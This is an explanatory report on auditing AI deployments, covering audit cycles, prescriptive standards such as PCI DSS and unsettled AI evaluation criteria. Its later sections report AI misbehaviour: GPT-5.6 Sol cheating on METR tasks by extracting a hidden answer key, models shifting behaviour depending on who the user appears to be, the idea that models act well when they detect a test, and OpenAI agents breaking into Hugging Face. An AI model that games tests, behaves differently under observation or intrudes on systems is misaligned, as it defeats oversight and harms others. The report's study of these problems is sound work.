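# Audit findings, interim measures and restart conditions for AI deployments

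## The steps of an audit cycle and the people in it

In an audit, people who do not run a system or organisation examine it against stated criteria and report their conclusion. Accountants audit the books of public companies every year. Aviation and nuclear authorities similarly examine maintenance records and safety procedures, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to let outsiders do similar work. The auditor's report comes about halfway through the audit cycle. Afterwards, somebody has to make any fault temporarily safe, repair it, find its cause, check the repair and decide when the matter is closed. If the fault was serious enough to stop the system, somebody also has to decide when it may restart.

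### A relief valve that opens too late

An invented example shows every step of an audit cycle. A steel vessel at a chemical plant has a relief valve, a spring-loaded device that opens by itself when the pressure climbs too high and vents the contents before the vessel can burst. The plant's maintenance standard requires the valve to open at 10 bar, give or take 0.3 bar. This is the criterion, the requirement or threshold against which an auditor judges the evidence. An auditor reviewing the maintenance department picks this valve from a list, asks a technician to put it on a test bench, and watches it open at 11.4 bar, as measured by a gauge she brought with her. Her evidence is this reading and the valve's service records.

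She now has a finding, which is a documented gap between a criterion and what the auditor observed. In her note she records both pressures, the valve's serial number and the test date. She also records a severity, the grade that determines how fast and how strongly others must respond. A relief valve that opens late has a much higher severity than a missing signature in the service log.

A new valve will take three weeks to arrive. If the rules for such vessels let the plant keep running, it needs an interim measure, a temporary safeguard that lowers risk while the defect remains (some standards call it a compensating control or compensatory measure). The plant might cap the pressure at 6 bar and post an operator at the gauge with orders to cut the feed at 7. The valve is still faulty, so the vessel's safety now depends on the operator staying alert. If the plant shuts the vessel down instead,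 it needs a restart condition, which someone must show has been met before a stopped system may run again. A bench test of the new valve at the right pressure would be enough.

When the new valve arrives, a fitter installs it. This is a correction, the repair of the instance that the auditor found. It doesn't explain why the old valve opened late. Suppose the workshop's gauge reads low, so technicians who thought they were setting valves to 10 bar have been setting them higher for a year, and nobody noticed because the gauge was missing from the calibration schedule. (The valve would have passed if the auditor had relied on that gauge.) Replacing the gauge and putting the new one on the schedule is a corrective action, a change that removes the cause to keep the defect from returning. The technicians also set 22 other valves with the bad gauge. Those 22 are the extent of condition, which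 is how far the same defect, or its cause, reaches beyond the instance found. If the plant stopped at the correction, those valves would remain in doubt and the workshop would keep setting others too high.

In verification, someone other than the person who made the fix checks that it is in place and works. For the valve, a second technician can do this on the bench in an afternoon. Verifying the calibration schedule takes longer, because the only convincing evidence is that somebody did calibrate the gauge some months later. Closure is the recorded decision that a finding needs no further action, and the record should show who made it and on what evidence. The next audit can then start by checking whether any closed findings have come back.

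### Audits and neighbouring activities

The bench test alone was an inspection, and an inspector could have stopped once the valve failed. The auditor was using the valve as a sample to find out whether the maintenance department keeps its valves within limits.

| Activity | What it looks at | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | One item, at one moment, against a requirement | A pass or a fail |
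| Evaluation | What an AI system does or can do | A measurement, or a claim about the system |
| Audit | A system or organisation, against stated criteria | Findings and a reported conclusion |
| Certification | Whether a product or organisation meets a standard, often by way of an audit | A certificate, usually with an expiry date |
| Continuous monitoring | Signals from a system while it runs | Readings and alarms |

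Continuous monitoring cannot replace the rest of the audit cycle. A pressure sensor on the vessel sends readings to the control room all day, but it would never have exposed the late valve, because the fault appears only at a pressure the vessel almost never reaches.

Much of the outside work on AI so far has been evaluation. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes this as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included offensive hacking, the planning of laboratory work, and scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Even an excellent test of this kind may yield no finding, since without a criterion there is no gap to document, but an audit can use the result as one kind of evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an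 internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside checks on the leading developers mostly covered narrow technical claims of this sort, plus security certificates, with little sign that anyone was examining how the companies govern themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, went somewhat further by assessing whole companies rather than single models. The participating developers told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

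The terms are not yet standardized. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" broadly to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for work in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper also uses "verification" for confirming that any claim is true, whereas a plant engineer would use it for checking a repair. It grades audits by how much the auditor takes from the company on trust.

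### Who does what

The auditee is the organisation being audited, here the plant, and is responsible for the repair. Stein and colleagues divide the auditor's work into three tasks: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. A different body can do each task.

An internal auditor works for the auditee but reports to its board, not to the managers whose work is under review. As Gomez and colleagues explain, this reporting line gives internal auditors whatever independence they have, and in principle they have unrestricted access to internal information. A company may hire an outside firm to do some or all of the internal audit work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk processes and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

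An external auditor comes from outside the auditee's organization but usually works under a contract with it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a California lawmaker's worry that this creates a conflict of interest. A standard setter writes the criteria; for relief valves, this is typically an engineering society. A regulator is the public body that can make a standard compulsory and punish a breach. Regulators vary widely in how much auditing they do themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine American regimes and found that public bodies take a heavy part in all three tasks in aviation. For the security of radio-frequency devices, however, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

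The last role belongs to whoever has authority to stop operation. At the plant this could be a shift supervisor, a safety manager or the regulator. It should not be the production manager alone if she has a batch to deliver by Friday. Stopping the vessel means she will certainly miss the deadline, while letting it run will have no consequences for her in most weeks, because a relief valve matters only when something else has already gone wrong. Even in good faith, she can read a doubtful gauge in favour of the schedule, and every week without an explosion will seem to confirm her judgement. If she is wrong and the vessel bursts, the people standing next to it will suffer the harm.

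She has a fair case. She knows the plant, and she is there at three in the morning when the safety manager is not. An official who loses nothing from a delay may also stop things too readily, and staff who expect that will learn not to report faults. A reasonable arrangement lets anyone near the vessel stop it, but leaves the decision to continue or restart to someone who doesn't face the deadline. It also helps to agree on the grounds for these decisions beforehand. Stein and colleagues recommend that AI developers commit, before an audit, to specific actions for specific results, so that there is less to argue about when the results come in.

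Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI developers to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release can keep its date. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, addresses part of the problem. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems in them. On that description, none of the four layers includes an express power to halt a model, though the board committee comes closest.

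### What an AI deployment consists of

In an AI audit, the deployment takes the place of the vessel and its valve. A deployment is a particular model version with its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and users, whether outside the developer or inside it. The model is the trained system that turns input into output, and prompts are the standing instructions that define its job. Tools are programs the model can operate, such as a web search, an email account or a payment system, and permissions determine which of them it may use without approval. Safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that raise an alarm.

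A deployment inside the developer matters as much as a public product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the gravest risks of losing control may arise in internal use, long before release, and many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo tests models for scheming and sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it can point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Apollo's account, the trouble began well before the stage when outsiders used to test models, so testing the finished version could not have caught it.

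An AI deployment may change within days of passing an audit. The developer can swap in a new model version, the operator can rewrite the prompt in a minute, and an administrator can let an assistant that previously only answered questions issue refunds. New users also bring requests that nobody tried during the audit. Brundage and colleagues say that some audit conclusions hold for only days or weeks, and they propose that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. In the scheme that Gomez and colleagues use, assurance about the model itself decays fastest, assurance about the surrounding technical systems more slowly, and assurance about governance (who may approve a release, who is told of a problem) slowest of all. They put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A conclusion can also become outdated while the deployment stays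 unchanged, because outsiders keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

The auditor of an AI deployment has to record the model version, the prompt, the tools, the permissions and the group of users, because a serial number is not enough to identify what she examined. A verifier who comes back two months later has to check whether that combination still exists. A repair that works on one model version is only weak evidence that it will work on the next.

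### AI auditing in late 2026

Most AI auditing remains voluntary, and the terms of each audit are negotiated separately. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. For METR's risk report, for example, the participating companies approved which of their non-public information could be disclosed.

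Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company hardware and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

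OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, covers four assessors working under different terms: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment (their fit with what the developer intends) or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that includes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to provide model checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires.

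Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company under examination sets different terms for each examiner. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Researchers made similar complaints in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), including that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. This answer is accurate as far as it goes, but the lack of a standard also explains the complaints, because without one an assessor gets whatever access it can negotiate.

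The law is further behind. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the American rules, but this is a duty of disclosure. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the two California statutes of September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Auditors do not have to register until January 2029. In Illinois, annual independent audits begin in 2028. Several bills in Congress would add a federal audit duty, but none had become law by late November 2026.

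## Auditing against a prescriptive standard

The relief valve in the plant example was easy to judge because the plant had a number to judge it by. A prescriptive standard provides such criteria for a whole industry by setting out what an organisation must do and, usually, how to check it. One of the most detailed covers payment cards. Visa, Mastercard and other large card brands formed a council to write common security rules for everyone who handles card data, from web shops to banks. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, has twelve principal requirements, which break down into several hundred pages of detailed ones. The card brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for merchants), not the Council, decide who must comply.

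### One requirement, from wording to verdict

Requirement 6.3.3 of PCI DSS version 4.0.1 covers security patches, the updates that fix weaknesses in software. A company must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release. It must install all other applicable patches within "an appropriate time frame", which it sets from its own assessment of the risk. The accompanying guidance gives the example of 60 days for high-risk vulnerabilities and 90 days for the rest. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*, the 2024 revision restored older wording that limits the one-month deadline to critical vulnerabilities.

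The standard gives two testing procedures for the requirement. The assessor (the standard's word for the auditor) examines the company's policies and procedures to see whether it has a process for installing patches on time. She then examines the systems and compares their installed patches with the latest patch information. The evidence for this requirement consists of documents, configuration files and logs, but for other requirements she may also have to interview staff or watch them perform a task.

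Suppose a retailer has 30 servers and 400 tills of two models. The assessor can't inspect them all, so she must pick a sample from the complete list without the retailer's influence. The sample must include both models of till and every type of server in use. It can be smaller if the retailer patches all its machines through one standard process and she has checked that the process works. If she discovers halfway through that it doesn't, she should enlarge the sample.

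Suppose a critical patch came out on 3 March. The logs show that the retailer installed it on one server on 27 March, a week before the deadline, and on one till on 20 April, 17 days late. Any two assessors with the same logs would agree about both machines. They would need the logs because by June the till has the patch too, and comparing patch lists alone would show nothing wrong.

Under the standard, the assessor marks each applicable requirement "in place" or "not in place". A control that the company has scheduled for next month is not in place. Some requirements may not apply, so a shop that stores no card numbers skips the rules on protecting stored ones. A company with a genuine, documented obstacle can satisfy most requirements through a compensating control, a form of interim measure that the assessor must review every year. After the company fixes whatever was not in place, the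 assessor checks the fixes and the company submits an updated report.

So far this is close to the bench test of a valve, but the result depends on which flaws count as "critical". A separate requirement has the company rank its own vulnerabilities, and the PCI Security Standards Council confirms in its FAQ that the company can consider an outside rating, weigh it against its own environment and assign a different one. If the retailer grades a flaw as high rather than critical, the one-month deadline for the patch no longer applies and the retailer sets its own. The assessor can object that the ranking method is poor, but she is then arguing about judgement rather than dates. The test also depends on the retailer's inventory of its own software, because nobody will look for patches for a forgotten component.

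### Fixing the objective and leaving the means open

Since version 4.0, companies have been able to meet most requirements in a second way, which the Council calls the customized approach. Each eligible requirement has a stated objective, which the company may reach by any means it can justify. For the patching requirement, the objective is that "system components cannot be compromised via the exploitation of a known vulnerability".

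The retailer's tills might need six weeks of testing before each patch, while a filter in front of them could block attacks on a new vulnerability within a day of its announcement. The retailer would miss the patching deadline every time under the standard's ordinary route, called the defined approach. The customized approach lets it argue that the filter meets the objective, perhaps better than a patch that arrives after four weeks. It has to document the filter, analyse the risk, test that the filter works, monitor it afterwards and give all this evidence to the assessor.

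The assessor then has to write her own tests, because the standard contains none for a custom control. If she helped design the filter, she may not write the tests or carry out the assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council intends the customized approach for companies with mature risk management and warns that it takes more documentation and effort than the defined approach. Some requirements have no stated objective, so companies cannot use the customized approach for them.

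The assessor's task changes more than the paperwork suggests. She can use a log to confirm that a patch was installed on 27 March, but not that a till is impossible to compromise. Even if the filter blocks twenty of her attacks, the twenty-first may get through. Another competent assessor might choose different attacks and reach the opposite verdict. The retailer gains freedom, and possibly better security, but its result is harder to compare with anyone else's.

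### What each kind of rule asks an auditor to judge

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work to which they apply. A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage and specifies equipment or steps, which makes it prescriptive in the sense used here. A performance-based rule applies to the output stage and specifies a result. A management-based rule applies to the planning stage and requires the organisation to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. The patching requirement contains elements of all three.

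| Type of rule | Example from the patching requirement | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Install critical patches within one month | Whether the company took the step on time |
| Performance-based | No attacker can get in through a known vulnerability | Whether the result holds, including against attacks nobody has tried |
| Management-based | Rank the other vulnerabilities and set deadlines for them | Whether the company's plan is sound, and whether it follows the plan |

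Food inspection shows why a regulator would give up a prescriptive standard, even though it is easier to audit. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does little against bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to find the points in their own process where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any deviation. A plant doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors may review the plan and its records and take their own samples. An inspector can easily check whether the plant recorded its cooking temperatures, but judging whether it chose the right temperature requires knowledge of both the product and the production line.

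According to Coglianese and Lazer, management-based rules can work well when the regulated firms differ greatly from one another and their results are hard to monitor. The firms know their own risks best, and they may follow rules more willingly if they wrote them. But these rules leave it unclear what good management is, so the auditor has to judge. With a prescriptive rule, the auditor doesn't have to make that judgment, but a company may take every step on the list and still cause harm in a way the list doesn't cover.

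### Scanners and a shop full of holes

If a prescriptive standard has a clear advantage, it should be reliability, because auditors who follow the same written steps and tests ought to reach the same verdict on the same system. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested this on the quarterly security scan, the part of the card industry's system that reaches the most merchants. In the scan, an outside company probes a merchant's website automatically. At the time of the study, presented at a conference in November 2019, merchants of every size had to pass the scan, but on-site audits were compulsory only for the largest merchants and some of those in the next tier.

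The researchers built a web shop that sold nothing and planted 35 vulnerabilities in it. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of these, and the card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of the 29. The researchers then signed up with scanning services as ordinary customers. Two of the eight services they chose never quoted a price, which left six, four of them on the Council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with all 35 vulnerabilities in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service required for certification and repeated the scan until the shop passed. The remaining vulnerabilities were those a merchant could leave unfixed and still be certified.

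All six certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best scanner detected 21 of the 29 and the worst detected 7. By the researchers' count, the best one left seven vulnerabilities in the shop it certified, and the other approved scanners left 15 or 18. None of the six detected that the shop sent passwords over an unencrypted connection, or found the two planted faults that let an attacker enter database commands in a login form. The best scanner also wrongly flagged the shop's currency menu as a fault, so the researchers had to rewrite sound code to obtain their certificate.

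The scanners missed flaws partly because such faults are hard to find from outside. The researchers later tried four general-purpose web scanners, which did little better on the flaws that the card-industry scanners had missed. All six card-industry scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the whole internet, but four passed the shop anyway. That is harder to excuse, because the industry's scanning guide clearly treats such exposure as grounds for refusing a certificate. Rahaman and colleagues point to the scanners' incentives, since a merchant that keeps failing may take its business to a more lenient one.

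The study covered only six services, and two of them shared the same scanning machinery, so it produced five independent results. The Council told the researchers that it warns or removes scanners when customers complain, and that it keeps changing its own test sites so that scanners can't be tuned to pass them. The study also doesn't show how well human assessors perform on site, where requirements such as patching should be checked.

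To find out whether real shops had similar faults, the team wrote a scanner that could run 17 of the tests without disturbing a live site, and ran it on 1,203 shops that took card payments. It found at least one violation in 94 per cent of them, and in 86 per cent (1,031 shops) at least one that should have disqualified the shop from holding a certificate. The scanner seems reliable, with one false alarm in a manual check of 100 sites. But the researchers assumed that the shops held certificates, because their banks would demand them, and did not confirm this for each shop.

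The 86 per cent figure also combines faults of very different severity. About half of the 1,031 shops had only one disqualifying fault. By far the most common fault, found in 760 shops, was loading scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had tampered with them. Thieves must compromise such a script before they can use it to steal card numbers. The 59 shops with a database port open to the internet were at more immediate risk. Since 31 March 2025, the standard has required companies to have a method for assuring the integrity of every script on their payment pages.

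### Target's certificate

The most famous failure in this system involved a human assessor. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the American retailer Target said that the security firm Trustwave had certified it as compliant on 20 September 2013. Within weeks, thieves had malware on Target's network, and by December they had stolen the details of 40 million payment cards. Target then hired Verizon to probe its network. According to Verizon's confidential report, which KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained, nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store.

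The trade journal Digital Transactions placed Target on a growing list of retailers and payment processors that had passed their annual assessment and reported a breach less than a year later. *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others (2014)* counts at least six other companies that suffered breaches after a clean review from Trustwave. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm that assesses many large companies will have some clients that are breached by chance, and nobody can judge the breach rate without knowing the total number of clients.

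The card industry says that in such cases the certificate was correct when it was issued and the company fell out of compliance afterwards. This can happen if, for example, a new server goes live without its patches a week after the assessor leaves, and then neither she nor the standard is at fault. For Target, the lapse would have had to occur in the few weeks between the certificate and the malware. A company could easily miss a patch in that time, but a network without internal barriers usually takes longer to develop. It seems more likely that the assessor overlooked the weakness, that it lay outside what she examined, or that the standard allowed it. If the standard allowed it, the cards could have been exposed even if every verdict was correct.

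If the industry gives the same reply after every breach, a certificate cannot reassure anyone beforehand, because it will be treated as lapsed whenever thieves get in. A bank or a customer wants to know how likely a certified shop is to stay safe until the next assessment, and a yearly check provides fairly little evidence of that.

### An old rule and a new tool

Prescriptive rules are valuable for AI partly because they can apply to a company's use of a technology that didn't exist when the rules were written, and the inspector may not need to understand the technology at all.

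In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had released its products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients. Its owner told the inspectors that she used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA rules. The agents had drafted drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product.

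The firm had never done process validation, in which a manufacturer shows that its process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors raised this, the owner said she hadn't known it was required because the AI agent had never told her.

FDA relied on the existing manufacturing rules, which give a firm's quality control unit the job of approving procedures and specifications and which require written production controls. It did not test the agent, ask how often it was wrong, or compare its drafts with a human expert's. The firm broke the first rule because nobody there had properly reviewed the drafts, whatever the quality of the text, and it broke the second because it had not done the required validation. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear everything the agent produces.

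According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time FDA had cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI under these rules, which companies were already following on paper in the 1970s. An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) didn't think the agency opposed AI as such. The letter supports that reading, since it lets the firm keep using agents as long as a person checks the output.

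Purolea was an easy case because a firm with insects in the building and no microbial testing would have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. A harder case would be an otherwise compliant manufacturer whose quality manager signs off forty AI drafts a day, spending a minute on each. Her signature would be on every document, so an inspector who looked only for signatures would pass the firm. The rule makes a missing review easy to spot, but whether a review was adequate is again a matter of judgement, and the only way to tell may be to check the drafts for errors she should have caught.

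### What a prescriptive criterion needs

A prescriptive rule needs a condition that an outsider can observe, such as an installation date or whether a review took place. An outsider can't observe that something "cannot be compromised", so the customized approach requires the assessor to design her own tests.

A prescriptive standard also needs a test that gives the same result when someone else repeats it. The card industry specified what scanners must look for and which flaws must lead to failure, but left each company to build its own scanner. Detections for the same shop on the same settings ranged from 7 to 21. The Council tests each scanner on a site with known flaws before approving it, which is sensible but evidently not sufficient.

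Third, a prescriptive standard needs a known link between the condition it sets and the harm it is meant to prevent. Patching has such a link, because attackers use published vulnerabilities and a patch closes them. The one-month limit is less well founded, because it is a compromise between how fast attackers move and how long companies need for testing. If attackers come to need only days, a company could meet the deadline every month and still be exposed for most of it. The assessor would still be correct to record "in place", but that finding would be weaker evidence that the company is protected. Someone has to keep checking whether the rule still prevents the harm, because an audit against the rule doesn't test this.

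Finally, the technology has to change more slowly than the rule book. The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022 and gave companies until 31 March 2025 to meet some of its new requirements. Three years is tolerable for tills and web servers, but about ten major AI models would be released in that time at the pace Gomez and colleagues give. A rule that fixed a pass mark on a particular AI evaluation would probably be obsolete before it took effect, even if experts agreed on the evaluation, and they mostly don't yet. The rule Purolea was found to have broken has lasted better because it governs the people who approve a document, and their duty is the same whichever model wrote the draft.

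## Auditing AI systems when evaluation criteria are unsettled

An auditor can check whether a person approved an AI agent's drafts much as she checks a patch log. It is harder to judge how often the drafts are wrong, or whether a stranger could talk the agent into something harmful. Researchers have built many tests for such questions but have agreed on few pass marks. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria existed for the most advanced AI systems. In September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* still found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found auditors also lacked shared tools and legal protection.

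A committee could write a standard next year, but it would have trouble setting prescriptive criteria, because AI measurements currently fall short of all four requirements for such criteria.

### Behaviour that depends on who is asking

A prescriptive criterion needs a condition that an outsider can observe. A relief valve opens at the same pressure whoever tests it, but a model may behave differently when its input contains clues about the user. The answers an auditor gets may therefore not show her how the model answers everyone else, which is what she wants to know.

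Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this in a study that Transluce published in August 2026. They worked mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can put the user's email address into the text the model reads. They created 280 user identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known AI figures, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The model then did four tasks unrelated to the user's identity. It predicted its own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The researchers ran 100 items per identity in each set-up.

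The average effects were small. With a well-known AI figure as the user, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident about the exam questions. Its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own choices fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users. It also treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. In a test of 24 models from six families, 22 stated lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

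Two of the four tasks measure only what a model reports about itself, and the study found no case of a model hiding a dangerous ability from an examiner. Outright refusals were about as common for the AI figures as for ordinary users. But a shift of 7 points would matter a lot if the pass mark were 2 per cent. An auditor also can't rely on the model's written reasoning to spot the effect. The user's identity was mentioned in 64 per cent of reasoning traces from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in fewer than 3 per cent of those from the latest GPT and Claude models, even though their behaviour still shifted.

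It isn't clear why models behave differently when tested. A common worry is that a model recognises a test and behaves well on purpose, to avoid correction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* offers a simpler explanation, that the model gives researchers the answers it thinks they want. In one experiment, researchers told models they were in real use, which should have encouraged a scheming model to misbehave, but the models often stayed well behaved. Which explanation is right matters to whoever trains the model, but under either one, good behaviour in an auditor's tests may not carry over to other users.

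Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal a new problem before it happens. This is a reason to keep staged tests, even though they aren't representative of real use. An auditor could run the same prompts from her own account and an ordinary customer's, record which account she used each time, and compare the results.

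### Three results from one set of runs

A prescriptive criterion also needs a test that gives the same result when someone else repeats it. METR's time horizon, a widely quoted AI measurement, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

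In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally scores a cheated run as a failure. Under that rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheated runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

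If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the same transcripts would put the model under the limit on METR's usual scoring rule and over it on the other two. More runs would not settle this, because the disagreement is about how to score runs in which the model cheated. Somebody who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's work should count those runs as failures. Somebody worried about break-ins might count them as successes, since finding a hidden answer key also takes skill. The auditor therefore has to decide which harm to assess before choosing a scoring rule.

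METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This seems reasonable, but another auditor could weigh the same evidence differently.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the scoring. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models admit to being AI when asked directly. Disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 per cent among 17 text models. Question phrasing explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. Two careful auditors who write their own questions could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

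### Test material with wrong answers

A test can also give the same wrong result every time. SWE-bench Verified, on which developers have long reported scores, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The model changes the code to solve a problem, and automated tests decide whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This rate can't be applied to the whole set because the sample wasn't random, but even if every other problem was sound, at least 16 per cent of the 500 were faulty. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a similar set, and found flaws in about 30 per cent of its 731 problems.

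OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. Leaked problems make a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look less capable. Underestimating the model is the worse error if the score is meant to show that it is too weak to be dangerous.

Some checks on test material take little effort. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires the builders of an evaluation to show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample. They must also read the logs for tool failures that might hold a model back. These checks catch an evaluation that is broken throughout, but one solvable sample would not have exposed the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. Finding those requires someone to review each problem individually.

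Even when the test material is sound, a score doesn't directly measure harm. This gap is wider than it is for patching, because a programming score is weak evidence of whether a model will help a criminal break into a bank. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to specify which risk a test addresses and in which contexts its results apply. Readers can then at least judge how well a score supports a conclusion about harm.

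### Standards without numbers

AI models also change too fast for written rules to keep up. Several standards bodies have responded by leaving out specific numbers. NIST, the American standards institute, outlined a draft standard on AI testing that would avoid prescriptive methods because the methods are changing so much. According to AI Standards Hub, a 2022 specification on the quality of AI systems from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC gives no exact metrics or thresholds because they vary from system to system.

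Governments have agreed on a narrower area. In July 2026 ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, completed the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It does not cover evaluations of agents, the interpretation of results, or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). An auditor of an agent with access to a payment system would need guidance on all three.

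The omissions are justified, since a threshold that nobody can defend would be worse than none. But they make it tempting to treat whatever test exists as the standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that policymakers already do this by citing evaluations as though they had gone through the deliberation and consensus that produce a standard, when most are tools that developers use to improve their models.

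### What an auditor can use today

When evaluation criteria are unsettled, the obvious place for an auditor to start is the developer's own safety policy, because the company has already accepted it. These policies usually describe dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR judged that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. An audit against a safety policy can support the conclusion that the company kept its promises, but it can't show that those promises, which the company can rewrite, were good enough.

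Some promises are also almost impossible to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that promises outside testing of safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and good testers are available. An auditor who finds no outside test can't conclude that the company broke the policy, because the company may not have deemed a test necessary. The policy would be auditable if it named the deployments that need a test.

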